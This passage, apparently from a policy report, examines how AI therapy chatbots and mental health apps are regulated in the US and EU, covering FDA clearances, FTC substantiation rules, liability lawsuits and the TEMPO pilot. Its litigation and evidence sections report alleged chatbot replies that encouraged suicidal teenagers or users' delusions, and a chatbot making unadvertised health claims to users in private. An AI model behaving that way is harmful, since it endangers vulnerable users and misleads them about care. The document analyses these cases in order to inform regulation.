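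Other results also favoured Rejoyn. In the main analysis group, scores fell by at least half for 28.4% of Rejoyn users and 20.4% of sham users, though that difference could also be due to chance. Patients' own PHQ-9 ratings favoured Rejoyn by 1.58 points (p = 0.0029). But Otsuka had not adjusted these secondary tests for the number of outcomes tested, and testing more outcomes makes it more likely that one will look good by chance. By week 10, the difference on the main scale had shrunk to 1.03 points. The investigators attributed no side effects to the app. Together, the results suggest that Rejoyn probably helps a little more than the sham, but they do not meet the standard Otsuka set for itself.

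The FDA cleared Rejoyn because the legal question was whether it was substantially equivalent to reSET. Both were prescription apps that delivered behavioural therapy alongside outpatient care. Otsuka argued that moving from addiction to depression did not change the intended use, and that its trial raised no new questions of safety or effectiveness. The FDA accepted the comparison, and it could weigh the trial's results as a whole against a very low risk. A drug company whose only large trial had missed its main endpoint would have found it much harder to show substantial evidence of effectiveness.

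Reports on the clearance gave conflicting accounts of the trial. The trade site pharmaphorum reported in *FDA clears first DTx for depression from Otsuka, Click* that Rejoyn had met its primary endpoint, but the figures it gave came from the analysis of all participants. PsychiatryOnline correctly described the main result as "not statistically significant". Psychiatric Times (2024) reported that Rejoyn users had improved from where they started, which was also true of people using the sham.

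The FDA cleared Motivista by the same route on 30 July 2026, with Rejoyn as the predicate. Motivista, from Click Therapeutics, is a 16-week prescription app for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation and pleasure. The company's summary, published by the FDA (2026), describes a trial that randomly assigned 457 patients to Motivista or a control app designed to take up a similar amount of attention.

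Motivista met its main endpoint. Symptoms fell by 6.8 points on a 36-point interview scale in the Motivista group and by 4.2 in the control group (p = 0.0003), an effect size of roughly 0.36. The main analysis included the 400 people with a later assessment, and analyses that estimated the missing scores for the other 57 gave consistent results. The control group used its app on more days than the Motivista group did (80 against 69), so extra screen time cannot explain the benefit. The label covers patients from the age of 18, but the evidence is thinner for the youngest adults. Only four participants were aged 18 to 21, so for that group the company relied mainly on results from older patients and other research on schizophrenia.

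Motivista and Rejoyn now have the same legal status, although one passed its main test and the other did not. A doctor who knows only that the FDA has cleared an app cannot tell whether it passed. The chain of predicates also runs from addiction to depression to schizophrenia in two steps, which lends some support to Zuckerman's concern about equivalence. But each company still had to run a randomised trial in its own patients, because the special controls required clinical data.

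Neither summary describes a generative AI chatbot. A chatbot that treats people on its own would not fit a device type limited to prescription use alongside a clinician, so its maker would probably have to seek De Novo classification or full approval.

### The wellness line

A maker can avoid all of these routes by changing the intended use, sometimes with only a few words. *FDA Perspective* (Guerrieri, 2025), another presentation to the November committee, gives three examples of apps. An app that offers daily motivational tips to reduce stress is not a medical device. An app that gives people diagnosed with anxiety a "Skill of the Day" to help them keep using coping techniques falls under enforcement discretion, which means the FDA does not intend to apply its requirements. An app that provides computerised behavioural therapy for a psychiatric disorder is a regulated device. The FDA also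 uses enforcement discretion in its TEMPO pilot, which lets some makers gather evidence while patients use their products.

The FDA分 described the permitted claims in more detail in its *General Wellness* guidance of January 2026. A company may claim that its product helps people relax or manage stress, but not that it helps treat an anxiety disorder. It may mention a disease if it says that a healthy habit "may help living well with" the condition and if experts generally accept the link. The FDA's example is software that tracks sleep, work and exercise, which may help people live well with anxiety. The required evidence concerns the habit, so the company can mention anxiety on its label without testing whether its app helps anyone.

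The table applies these examples to Lantern. The wording is invented, and the software could be nearly identical in every row.

| What the maker says Lantern does | Likely treatment by the FDA |
|---|---|
| Helps you manage stress | Not a device |
| Tracks your sleep and exercise, which may help you live well with anxiety as part of a healthy lifestyle | General wellness product |
| Reminds people diagnosed with anxiety to practise a coping skill | Enforcement discretion |
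| Treats anxiety disorders | Device that needs authorisation before sale |

The last row is the only one in which the company would have to show the FDA evidence of benefit before selling Lantern. The agency warns that being in the wellness category does not establish that a product is safe or effective. A buyer who has not read the guidance could easily miss the difference between a claim to help people live well with anxiety and a claim to treat it.

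Congress limited the FDA's authority over wellness software. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that the legal definition of a device excludes software that is intended solely to encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. That exclusion has no separate risk test. The FDA's guidance requires wellness products to be low risk, but its examples of higher risk are physical, such as lasers, implants and needles. They offer little help in assessing a chatbot that claims only to relieve stress but responds badly to someone in crisis.

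The guidance may matter for Lyra Health's advertising because it lists claims of "medical or clinical grade" among those that take a product out of the wellness category. Horvath had previously found no FDA document that used the term "clinical-grade". The list appears in a passage mainly about wearable sensors, so Lyra could argue that it does not cover chatbots. If the list applied to every product, it would also rule out the FDA's own anxiety example, because it excludes products that refer to specific diseases. Covington's lawyers warned that ambiguities in the revised policy may make it hard to apply in practice.

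The FDA can infer a product's intended use from its advertising, its design and how the company sells it, as well as from its label, so a disclaimer does not by itself determine whether the product is a device. But the agency has said that it does not intend to examine low-risk wellness products to see whether they are devices.

European device law also depends on a product's intended purpose. Under the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation, the maker's labels, instructions, sales materials and clinical evaluation define that purpose. Software for lifestyle and well-being is not a medical device. Medical software needs a clinical evaluation, and if it informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, an independent body must usually assess it before sale. The regulation also bans misleading claims about what a device can do. Britain's rules derive from older EU directives, under which much software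 fell into the lowest risk class and makers certified it themselves. In its 2025 guidance on digital mental health products, the British regulator considers how the software functions as well as its stated purpose.

### Evidence for advertising claims

For most wellness chatbots and AI tutors in the United States, advertising law is therefore the main federal check on claims of benefit. The rule that companies must substantiate their claims dates from a 1972 FTC case against Pfizer, which had advertised that a sunburn product would anaesthetise nerves in sunburned skin. The FTC decided that a company needs a "reasonable basis" for such a claim before making it. The law review note *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* points out that a claim without that support is unlawful even if it turns out to be true.

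In a policy statement that is still the main guide to the rule, the FTC (1984) listed six factors that determine how much evidence is enough:

- the type of claim
- the type of product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of getting the evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

If Lantern's maker advertised it as a treatment for depression, most of these factors would favour requiring a randomised trial. The claim concerns health, and if false it could lead people to delay treatment. The FDA's advisers have also said they want rigorous trials. A true claim could benefit many people who cannot get therapy, which is a reason not to set the standard impossibly high. A trial conducted by phone has a moderate cost. If the maker claimed only that people could talk to Lantern at any hour, it would need little more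 than a record that the service stayed online.

Companies that refer to evidence, as in the FTC's examples "tests prove" and "studies show", must have the evidence they describe. The app maker in KFF's sample that advertised its product as "proven effective by researchers" would need research that proved it effective. A company cannot undo a violation by running the study later, although the FTC may decide not to sue if later evidence shows the claim was true.

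The FTC has defined a reasonable basis for health claims as "competent and reliable scientific evidence" (Arnold & Porter, *Has the FTC Changed the Game on Advertising Substantiation*, 2011). This means research that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods that experts in the field accept. In its 2022 guidance on health products, which also covers apps, the FTC says the evidence will usually need to be a randomised controlled trial.

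The number of trials became an issue in the case of POM Wonderful, which sells pomegranate juice. The company had advertised that its products could treat or prevent heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. In 2013 the FTC found many of the advertisements misleading and ordered the company to have at least two randomised trials before making such disease claims again. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld the finding and agreed that the FTC could require one trial. But the court held that the agency had not justified a blanket requirement of two, because the First Amendment partly protects advertising as speech. A second trial costs money, and while it runs the public may miss out on true and useful information.

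The ruling still allows the FTC to require two trials, but the agency must explain why a particular claim needs the second. Public Citizen's proposal for AI therapy is easier to defend legally because it concerns permission to sell a medical product, whereas the court ruled on what a company may say about a food.

Lumosity is a closer precedent for AI tutors. Its maker, Lumos Labs, advertised that its brain-training games would improve performance at school and work and protect against cognitive decline. The FTC charged that the company lacked the science to support those claims. In January 2016 Lumos Labs agreed to pay $2 million, and a $50 million judgment was suspended because of its finances. The order required human trials, randomised and blinded as far as practicable, before the company could make similar claims about performance. A company that says its AI tutor raises exam results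 makes the same kind of claim. The FDA's wellness guidance lists a claim to "enhance learning capacity" among those that need no FDA review, but the FTC can still ask for the evidence.

### Enforcement after the sale

DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026), a law firm analysis, counted thirteen FTC cases over exaggerated AI claims between 2024 and May 2026. Seven of the last eight concerned marketing to other businesses, so few recent cases involve products that people buy for themselves. This enforcement could still help some buyers of AI therapy and tutoring, because Lyra sells through employers and many tutoring companies sell to schools.

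One of the cases concerned Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and promoted it for general use. The FTC said that the company had trained the tool almost entirely on academic writing and that it performed poorly on other material. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* describes the final order of August 2025, which requires Workado to have competent and reliable evidence for its claims, keep that evidence, notify customers and report to the FTC for four years. The order closely fits the claims-based view because it removes the unsupported claim about accuracy but lets Workado keep selling the tool.

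The Air AI case shows the weakness of acting after the sale. According to the FTC, the company had misled entrepreneurs and small businesses about earnings and refunds since at least February 2023. The agency filed its complaint in August 2025 and announced a settlement in 2026. The court order included an $18 million judgment, but CFO Dive reported that the operators would pay only $50,000 because they could not afford the rest. A ban on selling business opportunities will protect future customers, but past customers will not get most of their money back. If a therapy app did not work, a refund could not make up for the months a user went without effective treatment.

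In December 2025, the FTC also set aside a 2024 order that had barred Rytr, which makes an AI writing assistant, from offering a service that could generate false product reviews. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, the agency did so because the alleged facts did not amount to a violation and the order burdened AI innovation, contrary to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Hogan Lovells, in *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, took the decision to mean that the agency will want evidence of consumer harm before it calls an AI product unfair.

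The withdrawal does not directly weaken the substantiation rule, because the Rytr case concerned what customers might do with the tool, not an unsupported promise about it. A month later the FTC resolved a case against Growth Cave, and DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving “AI-washing”* (2026) describes the agency's action against deceptive AI claims as continuing. But the Action Plan requires the agency to review all its final orders and, where appropriate, seek to undo those that unduly burden AI innovation. Because the FTC enforces the substantiation rule case by case, the rule's strength depends on the agency's willingness to bring cases.

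Implied claims make enforcement harder. According to an FTC training presentation, advertisers must substantiate every claim, express or implied, that an advertisement conveys to reasonable consumers. The name OhSofia! AI Therapy Chat probably conveys to many people that the app provides therapy, whatever its privacy policy says. The seller bears the burden of proving the benefit, but the FTC must first prove that the seller claimed it, which may require consumer surveys or expert testimony when the claim is implied.

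Unlike Pfizer's sunburn product, a chatbot can make claims about itself. It can tell a user in a private conversation that it will help with depression, even if the company's advertisements never mention depression. A regulator that reads only labels and advertisements would miss this reply, which may differ for each user and disappear from view when the chat ends. A duty to prove only what is claimed would also require little of a company that claims no health or educational benefit for its general-purpose chatbot.

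### Asking makers to state what they guarantee

One response is to make companies say what their products are supposed to do. Cooper, Guridi and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being*, interviewed 24 experts in technology, policy and clinical care and analysed more than 100 policy documents. They propose that designers state which benefits a tool guarantees and for whom, and name its "active ingredients", the proven mechanisms through which it is supposed to help.

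The team compares chatbots to two products and two services. A chatbot that guarantees relief for people with a specific condition, and has trials to prove it, resembles an over-the-counter drug. One that offers a proven technique to generally healthy people, without guaranteeing results, resembles a nutritional supplement. The team includes services because the way someone delivers a treatment can make it better or worse. A primary care provider must deliver effective treatment or refer the patient to someone who can. A yoga instructor leads exercises that may help students but does not promise results.

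Most of the experts thought a responsible tool should name its active ingredients and deliver them effectively, which is stricter than current law for wellness products. For example, makers of many apps in Mehrotra and colleagues' audit cited cognitive behavioural therapy without research on the app itself. Under this proposal, they would have to say whether they guarantee that users receive the therapy in a form that works or only offer exercises based on it. A buyer could learn more from that statement than from the word "evidence-based".

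The experts disagreed about whether it is responsible to sell a supplement-like chatbot. Some accepted small benefits with small risks, but others did not, partly because people who need a psychiatrist may use the chatbot instead. The experts were more concerned that such tools would displace clinical care, friends and family than that they would fail to improve symptoms. A modest claim therefore reduces what the maker must prove about benefit, but it does not reduce the harm if the wrong people rely on the product.

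Companies that claim less may also have a market advantage. Cooper and colleagues report that Woebot, an early therapy chatbot that used mostly scripted replies and once operated in more than 120 countries, shut down while seeking FDA authorisation. This was partly because the agency had not worked out how to regulate such a system and partly because newer chatbots were competing without seeking authorisation. On the claims-based view, a company with a good product will pay for the evidence and gain an advantage by advertising it. Woebot's experience suggests that this advantage may come too late, or be too small, if customers are willing to choose a rival that promises less and has not paid for testing.

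Clinicians in the study wanted every company, whatever it claims, to provide a proper assessment of suicide risk and a guaranteed referral to care, which they called non-negotiable. Industry participants wanted makers to monitor whether people were using the tools in place of care. They noted that this conflicts with makers' financial interests, because a company loses revenue when it turns away a user who needs a doctor.

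## The view that critics must first show harm

If a company claims very little for its chatbot, a duty to prove its claims requires almost nothing of it. Some people think this is right, because they believe critics should bear the burden of proof. In their view, companies should be free to sell AI products, and adults free to use them, until somebody shows that a product does harm. The courts can then make the company pay damages.

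The best-known general argument for requiring critics to show harm first is "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be able to try new technologies without first asking a regulator. Its leading advocate is Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. In *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), an essay on the Technology Liberation Front blog, he writes that the idea "switches the burden of proof to the opponents of ongoing technological change". He argues that innovation does more than anything else for long-term human well-being, and that societies learn by trial and error. In *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (2023), he makes the same case for AI and objects that a precautionary policy would treat new algorithms as guilty until proven innocent.

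The comparison with criminal law is weaker than it looks. Criminal courts presume innocence because a wrongful conviction can take away a person's liberty, whereas a company that has to wait for test results loses time and revenue. Thierer also accepts that the government may restrict some inventions, and in an interview with the Manhattan Institute he gives the example of a new drug with dangerous side effects. But doctors often know about a drug's side effects only because the law required the company to look for them before selling the drug.

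### The case for letting people choose

Adults already seek help from self-help books, life coaches, prayer and friends, and no regulator demands a randomised trial first. A woman who finds that typing about a bad day to a chatbot calms her down does not need a review panel to confirm it. This argument is strongest for comfort and company, which users can judge for themselves. It is weaker for depression, because depression often lifts without treatment and a user who recovers can't easily tell whether the chatbot helped.

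Therapists are also scarce. About 122 million Americans lived in areas with too few mental health professionals in 2024, according to US government figures. CBS News' *Can AI help fill the therapist shortage?* reports that Alison Darcy, the psychologist who founded the chatbot company Woebot Health, sees her product as something to use when no therapist is available, such as during a panic attack at 2 a.m. For someone whose realistic alternative is nothing, a trial that compares the chatbot with nothing is roughly the right test. The waitlist trials that the FDA's advisers disliked are therefore more relevant to that person than to a patient who already has a therapist. But the argument is weaker for users who would otherwise have seen a professional or talked to a friend.

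An untested chatbot may still turn out to be useful or not, as older drugs did when the FDA reviewed them after 1962. About two-thirds of those drugs passed and three in ten failed. A rule requiring proof first would have delayed all the drugs that passed.

Slingshot AI, a US company, made a version of the permissive case to the FDA's advisory committee in November 2025. Its consumer app, Ash, offers help with stress and relationship problems. According to the FDA's transcript, Derrick Hull, a clinical psychologist and the company's head of research, argued that labelling and transparency are better tools than heavier regulation. He asked the committee to tell the agency that generative AI wellness products can be low risk and that "the benefits of access outweigh any residual risk". He also said that the company discloses Ash's limits before people download the app and again while they use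 it, reminds them that it does not diagnose or treat, and directs them to human help in a crisis.

Hull's evidence was weaker than his conclusion required. He cited a ten-week study, run with a university, in which 72% of Ash users became less lonely and the rest stayed the same. He mentioned no comparison group, so the users might have become less lonely without the app. It is also odd that nobody got worse, since ordinary ups and downs should leave a few people in any group lonelier after ten weeks. A crude measure or participants dropping out may partly explain the result.

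Hull also said that the FDA had eased its requirements for low-risk mental health tools during the COVID-19 pandemic without any major adverse events. That is limited reassurance about today's products, because mental health apps rarely used generative AI in 2020 and makers of wellness apps have no duty to report injuries to the FDA.

### Woebot's closure

Supporters of lighter rules can point to Woebot as a careful company that regulation drove out of the market. It launched its chatbot on Facebook Messenger in 2017. In 2021 the FDA gave its program for postpartum depression a Breakthrough Device designation, which speeds up review of a promising product but does not authorise its sale. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reports that the company told users it would retire the app on 30 June 2025. *The Woebot Obituary*, a blog post, says about 1.5 million people had used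 it.

Darcy told STAT that she made the decision because of the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation (Aguilar, 2025, *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*). The company struggled with those requirements even before it tried to add generative AI. Generative AI created a second problem because the FDA had not told developers how to test products built on large language models.

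However, no regulator ordered Woebot off the market. The Digital Medicine Society's *Woebot Case Study* includes a notice that the FDA had not evaluated, cleared or approved the company's chatbots for adults, adolescents and new mothers. The company had therefore offered chatbots for years without authorisation, which it needed only if it wanted to sell one as a treatment. Darcy also kept the company open, with a team of nine people to build a new product that would avoid FDA review. The rules seem to have pushed Woebot out of the medical category and back towards the unreviewed one, which is a real drawback but not the same as driving a company out of business.

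The rest of the claim is that less careful companies stayed. Woebot was careful in some respects, since it mostly used scripted replies and sought a review that its rivals avoided. The general-purpose chatbots that drew users away from it did neither. But a careful company can also leave when no regulator is involved. Lazzaro (2025) reports in *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* that Joe Braidwood, a technology executive, closed his therapy app Yara AI in November 2025 because he had come to think it was too dangerous. Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025) quotes him calling AI "Not just inadequate. Dangerous" for someone in crisis.

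In both cases the founder's caution left the company with a burden that its rivals did not bear. A government could respond by making review cheaper for companies like Woebot or by making their rivals face review too, but only the first fits the permissive view. Slingshot itself has complained about rivals that escape the rules. When Illinois restricted AI therapy, the company blocked Ash there and asked users to email their legislators. In its message, which Fortune (2025) quotes, it objected that the law left unregulated chatbots "free to cause harm".

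### What a claimant must prove in the United States

If companies may sell until someone shows harm, much depends on how hard harm is to show. In an American product liability case, the claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective, that the claimant suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. The claimant must show that each of these is more likely than not. Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove that the company was careless. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, claimed under both strict liability and negligence, alleging that ChatGPT's design was defective and that OpenAI had failed to warn people of its dangers.

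Strict liability applies to products and generally not to services, so OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a "software-based service". A federal court in Florida rejected a similar argument in 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother's suit over her son's suicide. The court treated the Character.AI chatbot as a product because the complaint concerned specific design features, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The court also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech that the First Amendment protects. The ruling only allowed the case to continue. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

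Claimants often prove a design defect by describing a safer design the company could have used. This is difficult when the product is a language model, because engineers cannot trace a harmful reply to a line of code. Claimants can still criticise the company's choices, such as letting a conversation continue after a user mentions suicide. The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, alleges that ChatGPT neither ended such a conversation nor alerted the emergency services.

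California law gives claimants another option, which can require a company to prove benefit. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the state's Supreme Court held that a claimant must first show that a product's design caused an injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. If California courts treat ChatGPT as a product, OpenAI may have to prove in court a benefit that it never had to prove before release.

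Causation may be the hardest part to prove. OpenAI responded to the Raine family that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company also said he had told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. American courts have also traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which can break the chain of causation between an earlier wrong and the death. But the families have unusual evidence, because few other products leave a word-for-word record of how the victim used them.

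The litigation has grown quickly. In February 2026 a California court brought twelve cases together in San Francisco. By July there were about two dozen, and claimants' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 on 1 December, when it was still disputed whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that a federal judge refused in April to dismiss or pause a separate suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths.

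Even a failed lawsuit can bring out evidence. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that the main fight will be over discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. Plaintiffs will ask for OpenAI's internal safety tests and records of the risks it knew about. If those documents show that the company ignored a danger, the public will learn of it years after the product went on sale.

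Liability and premarket review are partly alternatives in US law. Michael Abrams fears that companies would use an FDA authorisation to defend themselves against people they had harmed, and this fear has some basis. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval of a medical device blocks many claims for damages under state law. A company that sells a wellness chatbot without review gets no such protection, which is a fair argument for the liability approach.

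### How the new European rules ease the burden

The European Union has kept the burden of proof on the claimant but made it lighter. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* notes that the original text said 9 December, which a correction published in May 2026 changed. Older products stay under the old rules unless the company substantially modifies them. An update may be enough to bring an older product under the new rules, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), and chatbot makers update their products often.

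Software counts as a product under the directive even if people only use it online, so European claimants should not have to argue over whether a chatbot is a product or a service. They can also recover for psychological harm if it is medically recognised. As in the United States, the claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But Article 9 lets a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. Under Article 10, the court must then presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

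- the company fails to disclose the evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use caused the damage

If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes, the court also presumes the causal link. A further presumption, which may matter most for AI, helps claimants who would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link because the technology is so complex. They need only show that the defect, the link or both are likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The directive's reason for them, quoted in the National Law Review, is that manufacturers "are better informed than the injured person".

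Suppose a European user of the hypothetical chatbot Lantern needs hospital treatment after weeks of conversations that encouraged her delusions. She can ask for the conversation records and the maker's safety tests, and if the maker withholds them, the court presumes a defect. She still has to link the defect to her illness, but she might not have to explain how the model produced its replies. Judges will have to decide how much evidence makes a defect or a causal link "likely", though they have some experience with such inferences. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* cites a 2017 ruling in which the EU's highest court let national judges infer that a vaccine was defective and had caused an injury, even without scientific consensus.

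These rules compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data. A subscriber who paid for six months of an app that did nothing has none of these losses. She could claim if she had put off treatment and become ill as a result, but she would have to prove that. So even liability law that strongly favours claimants gives a company more reason to avoid dangerous replies than to find out whether its product works.

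### Systematic evidence of harm

Lawsuits concern individual cases, so they cannot show how common harm is. The largest set of figures comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, which estimates how often ChatGPT conversations contain signs of distress. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People per week, at 800 million users |
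|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These numbers measure how many users may need help, not how many ChatGPT has harmed. People who are already suicidal may talk to ChatGPT because it is available. In a US government survey for 2023, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will include many people in danger. The numbers do show that much depends on how ChatGPT replies. OpenAI also tested its models on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and reported that its updated model responded as the company wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for the earlier model. The company deliberately chose difficult cases, so the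 remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. It had released the earlier model to the public before reporting either figure.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a randomised study by researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, comes closer to measuring an effect. Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They assigned participants at random to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

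People who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. But the researchers randomised only the type of chatbot and the topic, and participants decided how long to spend, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it. The differences between the randomised groups were small and mixed. Voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but that advantage faded among heavy users. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones slightly increased loneliness but tended to go with less dependence. Because everyone in the study used ChatGPT, the results cannot show whether people would have been better off without it.

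Slingshot reported that users of its chatbot became less lonely, and the MIT and OpenAI team found that heavier chatbot users were lonelier, but neither result shows that a chatbot was the cause. A critic who accepts the MIT and OpenAI finding as proof of harm should also accept Slingshot's as proof of benefit.

### Why rare harms escape trials

A trial needs far fewer people to detect an average benefit than to detect a rare harm. In a trial that measures depression, every participant's score adds information about the average, but only the few people who suffer a rare event add much information about how often it happens.

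Lantern's trial needed about 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.30. If 1 in 1,000 people like Lantern's users would attempt suicide during the study period without the app, and Lantern doubled that risk, a trial would need about 47,000 people, half of them using Lantern, to have the same chance of detecting the increase. In the trial of 350, there would be a 70% chance that none of the 175 Lantern users attempted suicide. The maker could then truthfully report that it had seen no serious events. With no events among 175 people, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 58.

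If a million people then used Lantern for the same length of time, there would be 2,000 attempts instead of 1,000. The extra attempts would be a disaster, but claimants might not win a single lawsuit on statistics alone. Half of the 2,000 people would have attempted suicide anyway, so the chance that Lantern was responsible in any one case is 50%, just short of more likely than not. If Lantern raised the risk by half and caused 500 attempts, the chance would be one in three. Claimants would need personal evidence, such as the record of their conversations, to raise the chance above 50%.

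Real trials are even less likely to find such harms, because researchers often exclude people at high risk of suicide. Outside trials, the company has the most useful data. It can compare outcomes for users of different versions, although its logs will not record most offline events. Thierer's trial-and-error learning depends on somebody noticing the errors, but the critics, who bear the burden of proof on his view, usually cannot see the company's data.

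### Acting on individual cases

Critics complain that companies can assert benefits freely while bereaved families have to prove harm in court. Companies can make the opposite complaint about legislatures, which can restrict a product without proving that it caused harm. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, for example, followed campaigning by a mother whose son had died. By comparison, the FDA would not accept a few moving stories from satisfied users as proof that a device works.

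A handful of cases is stronger evidence when the harm is otherwise rare. Thalidomide caused limb defects that doctors otherwise almost never saw, so a few dozen cases were enough to make them suspect the drug. Suicide and psychosis are common enough that they would occur among hundreds of millions of chatbot users even if chatbots were harmless. Still, if conversation records show that a chatbot encouraged a suicidal teenager, legislators can reasonably require companies to prevent such replies, whether or not that conversation caused the death. A broader rule, such as a ban on AI therapy, needs more evidence because it also takes the product away from people it may be helping.

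State attorneys general are testing a legal theory that relies less on causation. Eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. The complaints describe suicides and delusions as examples. But a state that sues over a misleading claim generally has to prove only that the claim was likely to mislead people, not that it misled anyone, which is easier than proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. To defend itself, OpenAI may have to show what evidence it had when it told parents that ChatGPT was safe.

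## The view that products may be released while proof is gathered

Lawsuits can force a company to reveal what it knew, but usually only after someone has been hurt. Supporters of provisional release want the company to gather evidence from the first day of use. The company still bears the burden of proof, and the eventual standard can be as high as under premarket review, but the product is on sale before the evidence is due.

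One argument for this view is that software changes quickly, so the results of a two-year trial may describe a product nobody uses any more. Real use also includes people a trial would have excluded, and it can involve far more people. A popular product could easily reach 47,000 people, the number a trial of the hypothetical chatbot Lantern would have needed to detect a doubled risk of attempted suicide.

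In return for allowing early release, the regulator keeps the power to limit the release to certain patients, require regular reports and end the permission if the results are poor. How well this works depends on details such as who collects the data and what happens when the permission runs out.

### How TEMPO and ACCESS work

The main American test of the idea combines two programmes, ACCESS and TEMPO. ACCESS is a ten-year payment model for Original Medicare, the directly government-run part of the US health insurance system for older and disabled people. It pays organisations to manage chronic conditions using technology, and the first group of them started in July 2026. TEMPO is an FDA pilot that lets organisations in ACCESS use digital devices the agency has not authorised.

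FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* limits participation to manufacturers based in the United States. The product must be a medical device that patients use alongside outpatient treatment supervised by a clinician, and it must not present a potential for serious risk to patients. It must also aim to improve outcomes in one of four clinical areas, including behavioural health, which covers depression and anxiety. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each area.

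A company begins by emailing a statement of interest that describes the device, the claim it wants to make and the legal requirements it wants the FDA not to enforce. The FDA then asks some applicants for more information, including data showing that the device is adequately safe and evidence for a "reasonable expectation that the device could provide patient benefit". That standard is much lower than the "reasonable assurance" of effectiveness required in ordinary device review. The FDA suggests that a company might support the expectation of benefit with a bibliography, copies of publications and a summary of unpublished information. A maker of therapy software could probably provide much of that support by citing existing trials of cognitive behavioural therapy.

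If the FDA accepts the company, the agency can state that it does not intend to enforce certain rules, most importantly the requirement for premarket authorisation. The FDA's examples also include the rules for studies of investigational devices, along with the requirements for informed consent and ethics board review. The agency decides case by case, so a participant may still have to follow some of these rules.

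According to *FDA opens a CMS-linked side door*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, an ACCESS organisation must obtain "enhanced consent" before it uses a TEMPO device. Patients learn that the device is in an FDA pilot and that the agency will receive certain data. The FDA's usual rules for research consent also require a description of the foreseeable risks, the benefits a patient can reasonably expect and the alternatives. Someone with depression could agree to join a pilot without understanding that nobody has yet shown the product to work, which is the kind of misunderstanding an ethics board exists partly to catch.

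The company then collects data on patients' outcomes and sends the FDA interim reports, perhaps every six months, on adverse events, new risks and progress. The company can offer the device for the agreed purpose only within ACCESS. The FDA expects it to apply eventually for ordinary authorisation, using the pilot data and whatever else the application needs.

The end of the process is much vaguer than the beginning. Each company proposes its own timetable. Hogan Lovells points out that the FDA's notice sets no limit on how long a device may stay in the pilot and describes no procedure for removing one. It is also unclear what happens if the data are negative or inconclusive, or whether a company could then start again with another trial.

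### Payment for improvement

ACCESS adds a financial test to the FDA's. Medicare normally pays for services, such as an hour with a therapist. Under ACCESS, it makes recurring payments that depend on whether patients reach measurable health outcomes. The programme measures depression largely with the PHQ-9 questionnaire and anxiety largely with the GAD-7, a similar list of seven questions. An organisation whose patients do not improve should earn less, however many sessions it provides.

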